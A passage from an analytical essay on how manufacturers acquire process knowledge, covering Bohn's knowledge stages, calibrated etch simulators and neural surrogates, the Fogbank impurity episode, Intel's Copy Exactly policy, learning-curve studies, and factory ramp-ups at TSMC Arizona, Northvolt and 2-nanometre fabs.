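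Statistical measures of what a model doesn't know can fail here too. A common method is to fit many plausible models and see how much their predictions disagree. *DEUP* (2021), a machine-learning paper on measuring a model's lack of knowledge, treats relying on this disagreement as a pitfall when none of the models can represent the true process. If humidity affects the process but every model omits it, their predictions may agree closely and all be wrong.

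If engineers have not listed humidity as a variable, its effects look like process noise to them. What they count as noise rather than ignorance therefore depends on which variables they have thought of. Bohn goes further and assumes as an axiom that the true network of causes in manufacturing is complete and deterministic, so all random variation comes from causes nobody has found.

It is useful to treat most scrap as a sign that there is more to learn about the process, but learning more won't remove the random variation in light. EUV lithography prints patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, whose photons arrive at random. Wu and colleagues give the relative spread in their number as 1/√N, where N is the average. At a dose of 30 millijoules per square centimetre, about 2,000 photons land on a square 10 nanometres across, and the number varies by about 2.2 percent from one such square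 to the next. On half the area, the spread is about 3.1 percent. An EUV photon also carries about 14 times the energy of one from the older deep-ultraviolet machines, so the same dose delivers a fourteenth as many. Engineers can reduce the relative spread by using more light or a film that absorbs more of it.

### Bohn's stages of knowledge

Knowledge of a variable comes in degrees. In 1994 Bohn used a scale of eight stages, from complete ignorance to complete knowledge. His 2005 version, which he applied to the history of gunmaking at the Italian firm Beretta, has six stages. This version grades what engineers know about a variable separately from what they know about its effect on something else.

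| Stage | One variable, X | The effect of X on Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody knows X exists, and its effects look like noise | Nobody suspects a connection |
| 1 | Engineers know X exists but can't put a number on it | They know X and Y are related, but not how |
| 2 | They can measure X repeatably | They know that X causes Y |
| 3 | They can set the average level of X, though it still varies a lot | They know how much Y changes when X changes |
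| 4 | They can keep X close to its target | They have a scientific model, with a formula and its coefficients |
| 5 | Complete knowledge, which engineers can approach but never reach | The same |

The columns depend on each other. Engineers can't set X at will unless they can set something that influences X and know how strong that influence is. But they can skip stages. Frederick Taylor, the American engineer who founded scientific management, discovered by accident that heat treatment improves tool steel. That discovery moved hardening from stage 0 to stage 3, and reaching stage 4 took decades more research.

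Alstete (2007), in *An assessment of knowledge growth stages in organizations*, asked employees of 50 companies to place their firms on the eight-stage scale. The companies fell between being able to measure and being able to control the average, roughly stages 2 to 3 in the table. The result is only a loose guide because it relies on employees' impressions of whole companies, while the 2005 scale grades single variables.

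A stage describes what one organisation knows about a variable. The same variable can be at stage 0 in a new fab and stage 4 in an older one, so a low stage doesn't mean that nobody has discovered the fact.

A new process also doesn't start at stage 0 in every respect. In electrochemical machining, a current dissolves metal into a fluid. The metal's hardness, which matters a great deal in ordinary cutting, makes no difference, but the fluid's composition and flow do. When Bohn wrote in 2005, engineers still had to correct the tool's shape by trial and error, because so many factors affect where the current flows. But they could measure the finished part in the usual way, and they had to add only moderately to what they knew about steering a tool by computer.

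Bohn describes how the makers of flexible manufacturing systems (groups of computer-controlled machines that can run unattended) could not work out all the necessary knowledge in advance and sell it with the machines. At the highest speeds and precision, each machine has its own quirks, and each plant and part adds its own requirements. Most of the problems were therefore new and local, and staff on site had to solve them.

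Factories can run without all these facts, though they may lose speed or yield. If a gauge shows that a film is coming out too thick, an operator can shorten the next deposition without knowing why the thickness drifted. Bohn calls this the "genius of feedback". Feedback works only as well and as fast as the gauge can measure. Factories can also work around a problem they don't fully understand. Programmers of early computer-controlled machine tools couldn't predict chatter, a vibration that ruins the cut surface, so they slowed the cutting down.

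### What simulators compute, and why they need real wafers

The standard software for simulating chip processes is TCAD (technology computer-aided design). In a plasma etch, an electric field drives ions from an ionized gas into the wafer. The software solves equations for charge movement, gas chemistry, ion bombardment and surface reactions to predict the shape of the trench as it deepens. Some programs track particles by random sampling, which is more accurate but can take hours or days per simulation.

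Deposition software calculates how much material reaches each part of a surface and how much of it sticks. For liquid films such as photoresist, engineers simulate the flow across the spinning wafer to predict how even the coating will be. Materials scientists solve approximate quantum equations for perhaps a few hundred atoms, for example to estimate how strongly a gas molecule binds to a film.

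These programs start from known physics, but they need numbers that physics doesn't readily supply. In a much simplified etch, the speed at which the trench deepens is

speed = F × s / n

where F is the number of ions hitting each square centimetre per second, s is the number of atoms each ion removes, and n is the number of atoms in a cubic centimetre of the material. For silicon, n is about 5 × 10²². If F is 10¹⁶ and s is 1, the trench deepens by 2 nanometres a second, or 120 in a minute. If s is really 0.8, it deepens by only 96.

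Anyone can look up n, but s depends on the gas, the film and the energy of the ions. A full simulator has many coefficients like s, so engineers calibrate them by etching real wafers, photographing the trenches in cross-section under an electron microscope, and adjusting the coefficients until the simulated shapes match the photographs.

A good match doesn't prove that each coefficient is right. If the engineers' value for F is a quarter too high and their value for s is a fifth too low, the errors cancel and the predicted depth is still correct. When they change the power, F and s change by different amounts, and the errors may no longer cancel. A calibrated simulator is therefore most reliable near the recipes used to calibrate it.

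A forecast can fail because the equations are wrong or because the starting data are imprecise. Chaotropy separated these two errors using film of a real double pendulum, a chaotic system. The standard equations, with eight coefficients fitted to recorded swings, tracked the pendulum for a median of 0.91 seconds. Two runs of the same equations, from starting positions too close for the camera to tell apart, stayed together for 1.40 seconds. The camera's precision therefore limited forecasts to about 1.4 seconds, and errors in the equations accounted for the half-second shortfall. A small neural network trained on the same film tracked the pendulum for only 0.50 seconds. This is one blogger's experiment with a deliberately simple network. Etching is also less sensitive to starting conditions than one double pendulum, because a recipe's results are averages over enormous numbers of particles.

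A calibrated simulator can give the depth of a trench that nobody has etched, so Chaotropy goes too far in concluding that only new measurements can extend what we know about the physical world. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Virtualization as a New Scaling Law for Semiconductor Devices Beyond Geometric Scaling*, argue nearly the opposite, that progress in chips will increasingly depend on how much fabrication and testing trustworthy simulated evidence can replace. But they still keep some physical runs as "sparse, information-rich probes for calibration and validation". The disagreement is about how far a model can extrapolate from its calibration points before someone has to etch another wafer.

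### Learned models inside and outside their data

Lu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *EPreNet*, trained a neural network to imitate an etch simulator. They ran the simulator on 918 recipes, which varied the chamber pressure, two power settings and the flows of two gases. Each run took about 1,300 seconds and produced 20 snapshots of a trench in silicon dioxide. They trained the network on 734 of the recipes and tested it on the other 184. For each test recipe, the network received the settings and the first ten snapshots and predicted the last ten in about 0.04 seconds each.

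On these recipes the network matched the simulator closely. Its pictures scored 0.992 on a similarity measure where 1 means identical, and the depth was off by about 32 nanometres. The trenches are about 720 nanometres deep at the reported etching speed, so the error is about 4 percent of the depth. Lu and colleagues give 1.6 percent because they divide by the height of the picture.

The gain in speed is also smaller than it looks, because someone still has to simulate the first half of the etch to supply the ten snapshots. The network could work from a single snapshot, but its error in the trench wall angle roughly doubled, from 1.4 to 3 degrees.

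These figures measure how well the network copies the simulator. The test recipes were new to it, but their settings came from the same ranges as the training recipes, so it was interpolating. If the simulator were badly calibrated, the network would make the same mistakes.

Lu and colleagues also tested their model on data unlike its training data. When they changed the width of the trench opening, the average error in wall angle rose to about 7 degrees, partly because very narrow trenches have too few pixels for a reliable measurement. They then tested the model, without further training, on microscope images of real trenches etched with two recipes. Similarity fell to about 0.93. The width at the bottom of the trench was off by 12 pixels for one recipe and 38 for the other, compared with fewer than 8 on the simulated test set.

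Both recipes were within the range of settings the network had trained on, so the main change was from simulated trenches to real ones. The network also had five starting images here instead of ten, but that had made little difference to the bottom width in simulation. Two recipes are a small sample, and the network has not been validated on other films or gas mixtures. Still, the drop suggests that even a familiar recipe needs checking on real wafers.

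Good enough records could move the boundary a long way, as they did for protein structure. For decades, scientists worked out the shapes of proteins one at a time by experiment. Then a model trained on those results predicted the shapes of nearly all of the roughly 200 million known proteins. Manufacturing data may be harder to pool. A protein's structure is much the same whichever laboratory measures it, while the result of an etch depends on the film, the chamber and the steps before it, and chip companies keep their results private. If they shared them, a model could fill in many of the missing values between recipes already run, but it would have much less to go on for a film that nobody has etched.

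## Working practices whose reasons nobody knows

An unrecognised practice is something workers do, or a condition they work in, that helps a factory make a good product without anybody there knowing that it matters. The short lead in the early TEA lasers was one. Such practices look like know-how until somebody changes the detail, the product fails, and it turns out that nobody knew why the process worked.

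### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in some American nuclear warheads. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee made it in the 1980s, and in the early 1990s the government decided to stop production and dismantle the factory. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that maintains the warheads, began a programme to refurbish the W76, a submarine warhead, and needed more Fogbank.

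According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by auditors for the US Congress, NNSA had few records of how the plant had made Fogbank. Almost everyone who knew how had retired or left, and only a small pilot plant was still standing. NNSA counted Fogbank among the programme's highest risks and made a sensible plan to open a new factory early enough for two years of practice, experiment in the pilot plant in the meantime, and develop a substitute that was easier to make.

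NNSA dropped the substitute almost immediately, partly because the Navy preferred a material with a test record and partly because NNSA had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. A review of an earlier warhead programme had warned NNSA that this assumption is often wrong. Money for the pilot plant ran out in 2003 and did not return until 2004. The factory opened about a year late. In March 2007 NNSA found problems in the final batches, and a crash effort called "Code Blue" failed to fix them in time. NNSA finished the first refurbished warhead a year after its September 2007 due date.

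In 2009 the Los Alamos weapons laboratory published an explanation, "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained", in its *Nuclear Weapons Journal*. According to the summary in TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes ...*, staff had reconstructed the process from historical records, but the new Fogbank was purer than the old and lacked an impurity that the warheads needed. Microsoft (2016), an editorial that retells the story for software developers, adds that the modern methods for cleaning the ingredients did not exist in the 1980s. Engineers struggled for months to find the problem, then changed the process to put the impurity back.

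The original makers apparently never knew that the impurity mattered. It was there because they had no cleaning method good enough to remove it.

NNSA disputes the common description of this as a case of forgetting. In answers to the public, reprinted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the agency denied that it had lost the recipe. It conceded that retirements had made the restart harder, but said the new Fogbank was as good as the original or better. GAO says flatly that the knowledge was lost. NNSA has a point about the impurity, at least, because it had not known that fact in the first place.

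The impurity also caused less of the delay than the popular account suggests. The new factory opened around March 2006, the trouble surfaced about a year later, and NNSA was making good Fogbank by spring 2008. If the factory had opened in March 2005 as planned, and everything else had taken as long, NNSA would have had good Fogbank by spring 2007, some months before the first warhead was due. GAO also notes that the factory's one-year delay almost exactly matches the programme's. The delay cost $69 million, of which $22 million went on fixing production, $23 million on reviving the substitute, and $24 million on keeping the warhead assembly plant on standby.

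### What the veterans could have told them

The first of the three questions, whether anyone already acts on the fact, is hard to answer here. The workers of the 1980s made good Fogbank, so in a loose sense they "acted on" the impurity. A stricter test is whether they would have objected if it had disappeared, as the lime-kiln operator did when the sound changed. A Fogbank worker offered a cleaner ingredient in 1985 would probably have been pleased to have it, so by that standard nobody acted on the fact.

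If NNSA had found every retired worker in 2000 and interviewed each for a week, it would have learned the order of the steps, how to handle the machines, what a good batch looked like and how batches usually went wrong. Some of this would have been valuable. When NNSA paid for more work in the pilot plant in 2004, it learned that certain techniques strongly affected product quality, and the veterans may well have known about those. But none of them could have warned it to keep the impurity. At best, someone would have described how they used to clean the ingredients, and the interviewer would have had to notice that nobody did it that way any more.

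Old purchasing and cleaning records, if they survived, could have suggested the same thing. Anyone who compared the old cleaning procedure with the new one would have seen a difference, but also many others, because the building, the machines, the staff and the safety rules had all changed. The warheads were a better record because they still contained Fogbank from the 1980s, which a laboratory could compare with the new batches. The comparison would show that the new material was purer, though most engineers would see this as an improvement.

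Calculation did not help much either. GAO reports that in 2000 the Los Alamos computer models were not good enough to show conclusively that the substitute would behave like Fogbank. The models had improved by 2007, but predicting the effect of a small impurity would probably have been at least as hard as showing that the two materials behaved alike.

So someone still had to make a batch with the impurity restored, see whether it met the requirements, and find out how much of the impurity was needed. NNSA also had to certify the revised process. Interviews and records could have led people to consider the impurity sooner, perhaps saving most of the months of searching, but they couldn't have replaced the trial.

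NukeWatch's *Curating the Stockpile*, a post by a group that favours disarmament, cites the episode as evidence that NNSA only had to put some emphasis on restarting production. That is roughly true, because the problem was solved with a year or so of work. But nobody could have predicted that year of work from the recipe, which matters to anyone who has promised a delivery date.

### Copying the pipe bends

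To guard against this kind of surprise, Intel avoids changing anything. It described this policy, "Copy EXACTLY!", in its own technology journal (Intel 1998).

Intel used to treat the move from the development fab to a volume factory as a chance to make improvements, so engineers bought the latest machines and adjusted the recipes. This worked while processes were simple. At the 1.0 micron generation, the first new factory roughly matched the development line, but the second and third made many changes to suit their own equipment and needed months of task-force work to catch up. Each factory was in effect learning the same process from scratch. At 0.8 micron, a reliability problem delayed a new factory and a new product by three months, and yields took about a year to match. Yields dipped so regularly after each transfer that staff called the shape of the graph the "Intel U".

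Some of the causes were very hard to guess. Air pressure and rinse water temperature, once too minor to worry about, now affected results. In one case, the length of a cooling hose on an electrode had a "catastrophic effect".

From the 0.5-micron generation on, Intel required a new factory to copy everything that might affect the process, down to the diameter of the pipes and the number of bends in them. It allowed exceptions only where copying was physically impossible, as with Europe's different mains voltage, or where a change had an overwhelming competitive benefit. In a Stanford talk transcribed in STVP's *Copy Exactly* (2024), an Intel leader says that the factories even have the same paint and floor tiles.

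Most of those details surely don't matter, but nobody knows which ones do, and copying them all is easier than finding out. Ordering the same floor tiles takes a phone call, whereas an experiment on them would occupy part of a working fab for more than a month.

After copying, engineers compare the two factories on the physical inputs to each machine, such as gas flows and temperatures, then on the result of each step, such as film thickness, then on small test structures, and finally on the finished product. If a comparison fails, they must find the cause and may not adjust the process to compensate. Suppose a film comes out 2 percent too thin in the new factory. Running the deposition 2 percent longer would correct the thickness. But if the film was thin because the wafer was cooler, it might also be less dense, and perhaps nobody measures density. The adjustment would then remove the only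 visible sign of a difference that could do damage 50 steps later.

Intel's approach is nearly the opposite of the feedback that Bohn admired, where an operator corrects a drifting film without knowing why it drifts. Feedback works well when someone is measuring the important variables, but Intel was worried about the ones nobody was measuring.

Copying also makes failures easier to trace. If engineers change five things during a transfer and the yield falls, the cause may be one of the five changes or a combination of two, which gives 15 possible causes. If they change 50 things, there are 50 single changes and 1,225 pairs to consider.

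Engineers can still pursue improvements under the policy, but all the sites have to adopt a change together, normally within a week of one another. Suppliers are a harder problem because they keep improving their own products, and an improved ingredient is what spoiled Fogbank. According to WikiChip, a supplier can't modify a part once Intel has approved it, and yearly audits check for changes.

Intel reported that the U had vanished. Gasser (1998), in *Achieving high microprocessor manufacturing output*, blames uncontrolled engineering innovation for limiting output at 1.0 micron and credits the policy with better results over the next three generations that used it. Both accounts come from Intel's own staff, and much else must have changed between generations, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The policy also required Intel to equip each copied factory with machines chosen years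 earlier for the development fab, and an executive at an equipment vendor complained in 2000 that Intel used some of the oldest equipment in the business. Most of Intel's competitors knew about the policy and chose not to follow it.

### When freezing a process beats improving it

*The Copy-Exactly Ramp-Up Strategy* (Terwiesch and Xu, 2004) presents a mathematical model in which a factory can improve in two ways. It can learn to run its current recipe properly, which raises yield, or switch to a better recipe, which lowers the cost of each unit it starts. The two conflict because some of what the staff learned about the old recipe doesn't apply to the new one, so yield drops for a while after a switch.

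They write this as two equations, for the rates at which two quantities change:

dx/dt = αv − βq

dQ/dt = q

Here x is how well the factory knows its current recipe, and Q is how much it has improved the recipe so far. The effort managers put into learning is v, and the rate at which they change the recipe is q. The number α measures how quickly effort turns into knowledge, and β measures how much knowledge each unit of change destroys. Yield rises with x and unit cost falls with Q, both with diminishing returns. The managers choose v, q and the production rate to make the most profit over the product's life.

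The numbers in the example show where the conflict comes from. Yield is 1 − e^(−0.05x), the cost of starting a unit is 1 + 8e^(−0.05Q), and β is 1.5, so one unit of change lowers x by 1.5. The cost of a good unit is the cost of starting a unit divided by the yield.

| | Knowledge, x | Yield | Cost per unit started | Cost per good unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New factory, old recipe | 2 | 9.5% | 9.00 | 94.6 |
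| New factory, after one unit of change | 0.5 | 2.5% | 8.61 | 349 |
| Experienced factory, old recipe | 40 | 86.5% | 9.00 | 10.4 |
| Experienced factory, after one unit of change | 38.5 | 85.4% | 8.61 | 10.1 |

The same change nearly quadruples the cost per good unit in the new factory and lowers it by about 3 percent in the experienced one. The new factory is on the steep part of the yield curve, where losing even a little knowledge greatly reduces output.

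This is only a snapshot, and the best plan over a whole product life is less cautious. The staff can rebuild lost knowledge, while a cheaper recipe keeps saving money until the product is withdrawn. The rule that comes out of the model is that managers should change the recipe when

value of one more unit of change > β × value of one more unit of knowledge

where each value counts all the profit still to come. (The difference also has to cover the cost of making the change.) In an example lasting ten periods, a factory that starts with x at 8, or a yield of 33 percent, should change the recipe slowly at first and fastest around the third period. If it starts with x at 2, it should leave the recipe alone for two periods and spend heavily on learning. That is a freeze, and it is the best plan in the model even if changing the recipe costs nothing.

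Freezing the recipe is more attractive when the process is hard to learn or easily disrupted. It is also more attractive when the product's life is short, because early sales make up more of the total, or when demand grows steeply, because a dip in yield then loses more sales. Chips often fit this description, which may be why the policy began at a chipmaker. A pilot plant has nothing to sell, so its best plan is to learn and change the recipe at a steady pace throughout, as long as its stock of knowledge never runs down to zero.

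The model covers one factory, with no randomness, and assumes its managers know α and β, which a real manager has to guess. It gives a reason to leave the recipe alone for a while, which is a less strict policy than copying floor tiles. Terwiesch and Xu don't model unnoticed details as such, but a process that depends on many of them would have a high β in their equations, since any change might disturb one.

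A more serious limitation for this purpose is that nobody in the model learns anything from changing the recipe. An earlier model by Carrillo and Gaimon assumed that change disrupts production for a time but adds to knowledge. Fogbank supports the second part of that assumption. A change in the cleaning method led people to discover that the impurity mattered. If the 1980s factory had kept running with the same ingredients, it would have gone on making good Fogbank and nobody would have learned why. Freezing the recipe protects the yield but also keeps people from learning what the yield depends on.

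### Knowledge that nobody in the building has

Unrecognised practices fall outside both what a factory's people know but haven't written down and what nobody knows yet. Making Fogbank depended partly on the ingredients used in the 1980s, and etching wafers at Intel depended partly on a hose. Thornton's complaint about the laser case applies here too, because no person had the knowledge.

Factory planners have to acquire this kind of know-how differently. Interviews fail, because workers can't report what they never noticed. Copying can work even if nobody understands the process, provided that the original is still there to copy and the new site can reproduce its conditions. NNSA had lost most of its original, and its new factory had to meet modern safety rules that the old one had not. Intel had a running development fab to copy, but even Intel could not copy everything, because a fab at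 a higher altitude has thinner air.

A learner who imitates experts is in the same position as Intel's copyists. A camera over the Fogbank line in 1985 would have recorded the old cleaning method, and anyone who repeated every movement with the same ingredients would have succeeded. With ingredients from a modern supplier they would have failed, and the recording would not have shown why. They would at least have known from the failure that there was something to look for, but nobody would have known what it was, and someone would have had to find it by experiment.

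No one can count the unrecognised practices in a working factory, because people notice each one only when something changes. Copying the original factory is therefore a reasonable way to handle them when a second factory runs the same process, but the first factory to run a new process has nothing to copy.

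## Which kind of knowledge holds up a ramp

Yield climbs during a ramp because operators get faster, engineers finish experiments, maintenance crews get new machines running properly, and managers hire better people. A learning curve shows only the combined result. Jovanovic (1995) notes that much of what looks like learning by doing comes from expensive early investments, such as training workers, assigning extra engineers, and getting newly installed equipment running.

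The effects of practice and experiments are hard to separate because the two accumulate together. Suppose that for every 10,000 wafers a fab makes, its engineers finish one experiment and the number of fatal defects per die falls by 0.1. The fab's records would be the same whether practice removed the whole 0.1, the experiment did, or each removed half. An analyst could separate the effects only with data from a period when the fab made wafers without experimenting, or experimented while making few wafers, and managers have no reason to arrange such a period.

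In one study that Lapré reviews, Sinclair and co-workers argued that total output only seemed to cut costs, because companies that expected to sell a lot spent more on research, and the research cut the costs. In another, Adler and Clark tracked the hours that two production departments spent on engineering and on training. In one department, engineering raised productivity and training disrupted it, while in the other the effects were reversed. Their explanation was that engineering helped when it made the product easier to build, but could disrupt production when it was meant to make the product perform better.

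Hatch and Dyer found that chip yields improved faster where companies gave job applicants screening tests and trained staff in statistical process control, the use of regular measurements to notice when a process drifts. Technicians with this training are also more likely to spot problems nobody knew about, so the finding isn't clear evidence that skill matters most.

One result slightly favors discovery. Two studies, one of bomber aircraft and one of tire cord, compared total output, time since the start, and the highest output rate so far as measures of a factory's experience, and both found that the highest rate predicted improvement best. Running a line faster than ever exposes its staff to new conditions, whereas running it at its usual speed mostly repeats familiar ones. But higher speeds also demand new skills, so this result doesn't settle the question. Cases where one kind of knowledge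 was scarce and the other was not provide more useful evidence.

### Drug processes with and without good theory

Some industries can predict far more about a new process than others. *Knowledge, Integration, and the Locus of Learning* (Pisano, 1994) compares two of them using 23 projects to develop manufacturing processes for new drugs. Chemical synthesis produced some of the drugs, and biotechnology, which uses living cells, produced the others. With either method, a company can experiment in a laboratory before it moves the process to a plant, which Pisano calls "learning-before-doing", or it can move early and learn in the plant.

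In chemical synthesis, projects that put more emphasis on laboratory experiments finished development faster. In biotechnology, more emphasis on the laboratory did not seem to shorten development. Pisano attributes the difference to chemists' deep theoretical and practical knowledge of their processes, which lets them learn things in a laboratory that remain true in a factory. People in biotechnology often described their processes as more of an art than a science. Pisano returned to the subject two years later in *Learning-before-doing in the development of new process technology* (1996).

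A change of scale illustrates the difference. If a chemist moves a reaction from a one-litre flask to a 1,000-litre tank of the same shape, the volume grows a thousandfold but the surface only a hundredfold. Each litre then has a tenth as much surface to lose heat through, so a reaction that stayed cool in the flask may overheat in the tank. The chemist can calculate this in advance and imitate it in a small trial, for example by insulating the flask. An engineer growing cells can also calculate that some parts of a big tank will get less oxygen. But she may have no theory of how the cells will respond as they drift in and out of those parts, and because a flask has no such parts, she may have to fill the tank to find out.

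If this is right, a shortage of facts held up the biotechnology projects, and more laboratory work didn't supply them. But splitting 23 projects into two groups leaves few in each, so a modest benefit in biotechnology could have gone unnoticed. Companies may also have done the most laboratory work on the hardest molecules, which would hide any benefit. And Pisano measured development time, but development ends before a ramp begins.

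The word "art" can imply a reliance on skill as well as a lack of theory. A field with little theory usually relies on people with good hands and judgment, so the biotechnology companies may have been short of experienced staff too. Pisano's comparison is better evidence of where facts come from than of how much know-how matters.

### Which projects reduced waste

In *Knowledge Driven Quality Improvement*, Mukherjee, Lapré and Van Wassenhove studied what one factory learned from each of 62 quality-improvement projects it carried out over a decade. The factory made tire cord, which reinforces tires, and had to scrap products with defects it couldn't repair.

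The researchers scored the projects on two kinds of learning. Conceptual learning meant using science and experiments to understand causes and effects. Operational learning meant changing something on the line and checking that it had the intended result. They call operational learning "know-how", but they mean a tested action, which staff can write down, so the term has little to do with unwritten know-how.

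Lapré, Mukherjee and Van Wassenhove (*Behind the Learning Curve*, 2000) then sorted the projects into four types and checked which types went with faster falls in the factory's waste rate. Only a quarter of the projects, or about 15, sped up waste reduction. The rest had no effect or slowed it down. Lapré and Van Wassenhove (*Managing Learning Curves in Factories by Creating and Transferring Knowledge*, 2003) quantified the effects of the two types that had one.

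| Type of project | Did staff learn the cause? | Did they test a fix on the line? | Effect of one more project on waste reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighting | Little | Little | None detected |
| Artisan skills | Little | Yes | None detected |
| Non-validated theories | Yes | Little | Slowed by 3.2 percent |
| Operationally validated theories | Yes | Yes | Sped up by 3.6 percent |

One more bad project therefore almost cancelled out the gain from one more good project. If the effects compound, fifteen good projects would speed up waste reduction by about 70 percent, before subtracting the effect of the bad ones.

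The non-validated theories often came from experts in the company's central research laboratory. The experts understood the science but hadn't developed their ideas far enough for a full-scale factory. This is strong evidence that general understanding is not enough, at least in a factory with as many interacting variables as this one. The experts presumably lacked facts about this plant's machines and materials that only trials on the line could supply.

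The artisan skills projects came closest to the tricks that veterans know, but they had no detectable effect on waste across the factory. Such skills may not be very useful, or they may have been very useful on one machine and never spread to the others. Lapré and colleagues favour something like the second explanation. They argue that knowledge acquired in one place is hard to spread in a complex factory, and that understanding the cause helps it spread. For example, a crew might find that its machine breaks fewer wires on Monday if they start it slowly, but another crew can't tell whether this applies to their machine. If someone also finds that the wires break because the lubricant is cold after the weekend, every crew knows to warm it.

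The difference between knowing a trick and knowing its cause matters because an AI that could watch every crew at once might spread the slow start without knowing why it works. It would then copy the slow start to machines that don't need it, until somebody checked the lubricant.

Workers' own ideas do sometimes pay off. Arthur and Huntley, whom Lapré also reviews, studied an auto-parts plant that shared savings with employees who suggested improvements. Costs fell significantly as the number of suggestions the plant had put into practice grew. The people on the line evidently knew useful things that managers hadn't acted on. (Some of the ideas may have been new even to the people who suggested them.)

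These were established factories, so none of this is direct evidence about a ramp. A tire-cord plant ten years into a quality programme has already solved the easy problems that a plant in its third month still faces.

### The same process with new people

When a company already runs a process well and starts it again with different people, the facts are mostly known and the new people mainly lack know-how. A company with plenty of experienced people mainly lacks facts when it starts a process that nobody has run before. This suggests the hypothesis that missing know-how delays copies of existing processes, while undiscovered facts delay first ramps. If so, copies should go quickly when experienced people come along and badly when they don't, and first ramps should be slow even with the best people in the industry.

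Adding a second shift is the cleanest case of copying a production process, because the building, the machines and the product stay the same. Levitt, List and Syverson (2013), in *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, used detailed records from an assembly plant of a major carmaker. Defects per car fell by about two-thirds in roughly the first two months of production. When the plant added a second shift, the new shift's defect rate started at about the level the first shift had reached.

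If most of the improvement had come from skills the first shift's workers gained, the second shift should have had to repeat much of their learning. Levitt and colleagues conclude that workers were an important conduit for learning, but that most of the knowledge did not stay with them. They connect this with the plant's systems for measuring and improving productivity. For example, a worker might report that a clip keeps snapping when she fits a door panel, and an engineer might then change the clip so that anyone can fit the panel.

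So the problems of those first weeks came mostly from facts about a new car that someone had to discover once. But a car assembly line is designed so that newcomers can learn each job quickly, and the second shift could ask the first for help. Levitt and his co-authors also measured the plant as a whole, which had little to relearn. A few of its hundreds of jobs may still have depended on skill far more than the average job did.

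In surgery, by contrast, some hospitals learned much faster than others. Lapré reports that Pisano and co-workers found this when they followed 16 hospitals adopting the same minimally invasive heart operation. In a follow-up, Edmondson and co-workers found that the hospitals differed more in the aspects of performance that relied on tacit knowledge than in those that relied on written knowledge. The hypothesis predicts this, because every hospital was copying an operation that others had already done. Surgeons also depend on their hands and their team in a way that someone fitting a door panel does not, which may explain why the car plant got a new shift up to speed so easily.

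Letmathe and Rößler (2019), in *Tacit knowledge transfer and spillover learning in ramp-ups*, used a laboratory experiment to test the effect of watching others. Participants went through a series of ramps, and those who could observe and imitate others learned the new tasks better. The experiment is good evidence that watching works, but it doesn't show how much of a real ramp depends on it. Experimenters have to choose tasks that someone already knows how to do, so undiscovered facts could not hold the participants back.

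TSMC's first Arizona fab is the best-known recent copy. It makes chips on the company's 4-nanometre process, which fabs in Taiwan had been running in volume for about two years when Arizona started production in late 2024. In October 2024 Rick Cassidy, who then led TSMC's American business, said that the share of usable chips in Phoenix was about four percentage points higher than at comparable fabs in Taiwan. If the Taiwanese figure was 80 percent, say, the Arizona fab had about 22 percent fewer fatal defects per die. (Yield falls exponentially with the average number of fatal defects, and the averages are 0.22 at 80 percent and 0.17 at 84.)

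This is a company's own claim about early production, and Cassidy didn't say which fabs were comparable. Even allowing for some exaggeration, a workforce with many new recruits seems to have matched a veteran one almost from the start. Know-how still mattered, but TSMC had supplied it by sending several hundred people from Taiwan, so the recruits' inexperience had little effect on the yield figures.

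Bekaert had less success copying its experimental line, even though the copies stayed within the company. *Creating and Transferring Knowledge for Productivity Improvement in Factories* (Lapré and Van Wassenhove) suggests this was because managers of the copies were less committed and their teams lacked the mix of specialists needed to solve problems that crossed departments. A written account of how the first line was organised left out those conditions, or at least didn't make clear how much they mattered.

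### Copies that ran short of experts

The Arizona fab also had trouble, but earlier on. In July 2023 TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, said that production would slip from 2024 to 2025 because too few workers had the specialised skills to install the fab's equipment. He said the company was considering sending experienced technicians from Taiwan to train the local workforce. Arizona's building unions disputed this and accused TSMC of looking for an excuse to bring in cheaper labour. Companies can have reasons to blame a skills shortage, particularly when they want visas, so such explanations deserve some suspicion.

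If Liu was right, the lack of know-how delayed this copy by about a year, all before the first wafer. Yield studies would miss such a delay because their data begin when production does.

An immigration raid in Georgia in September 2025 was close to a natural experiment. Officers detained 475 people, more than 300 of them South Koreans, at the site where Hyundai and LG Energy Solution, a South Korean battery maker, were building a battery plant. Many were there to install or prepare the equipment. LG already ran battery plants in several countries, so the process was familiar. Hyundai's chief executive, José Muñoz, said the raid would delay the plant by at least two to three months and that people with the right skills for this phase were hard to find in the United States.

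The raid removed experts but left the drawings, machines and recipes in place, so the delay gives a rough idea of how much the experts mattered at that point. The length of the delay is only an executive's estimate, made within days, and some of the delay came from fear and paperwork. It also reflects only a temporary loss of experts, and never having had them would cause a longer delay.

Northvolt, a Swedish start-up that tried to build a European battery industry from scratch, may be an example of that. Its first factory, at Skellefteå in northern Sweden, was supposed to make 16 gigawatt-hours of cells a year, but in 2023 it made less than 1 percent of that. BMW cancelled an order worth about €2 billion in 2024, and Northvolt filed for bankruptcy in Sweden in March 2025.

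Producers in China and South Korea were already making lithium-ion cells in enormous quantities, so someone already knew most of what Northvolt needed to know. But unlike TSMC's Arizona operation, Northvolt had no parent company to send several hundred people who had done the work before. It had to hire staff from many places, train a large local workforce, and get Asian suppliers' machines running with people who had never used them.

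A shortage of know-how probably doesn't fully explain Northvolt's failure. The company also tried to make its own cathode material (the expensive powder in the positive electrode) and planned several other factories while the first was failing. A company with better engineers but the same plans might still have run out of money. Still, I know of no reason to think that an unanswered question about battery chemistry was the main obstacle.

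### New processes in experienced hands

First ramps of new chip processes are the opposite case, because the companies that attempt them employ some of the most experienced people in the world. Intel, Samsung and TSMC have all recently started processes with gate-all-around transistors at about the 2-nanometre generation, and some had harder starts than others.

Intel's 18A process combined the new transistor with a second change, moving the power wiring to the back of the wafer. To keep the two sets of problems apart, Intel first tried the back-side wiring on a test chip with an older kind of transistor. This is learning-before-doing in Pisano's sense, and it probably removed some surprises. Even with that test and several decades of know-how, Intel's staff still needed many months of running wafers, and analysts did not consider the yield problems solved until the summer of 2026.

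If know-how were the main constraint, Samsung's head start should have helped. It began making gate-all-around chips in mid-2022, before either rival, so by the second half of 2025 its staff had three years of practice with this type of transistor. Yet the reported yield on its 2-nanometre process was then about 20 percent. TSMC started volume production of its first gate-all-around process in late 2025 and said yields were good.

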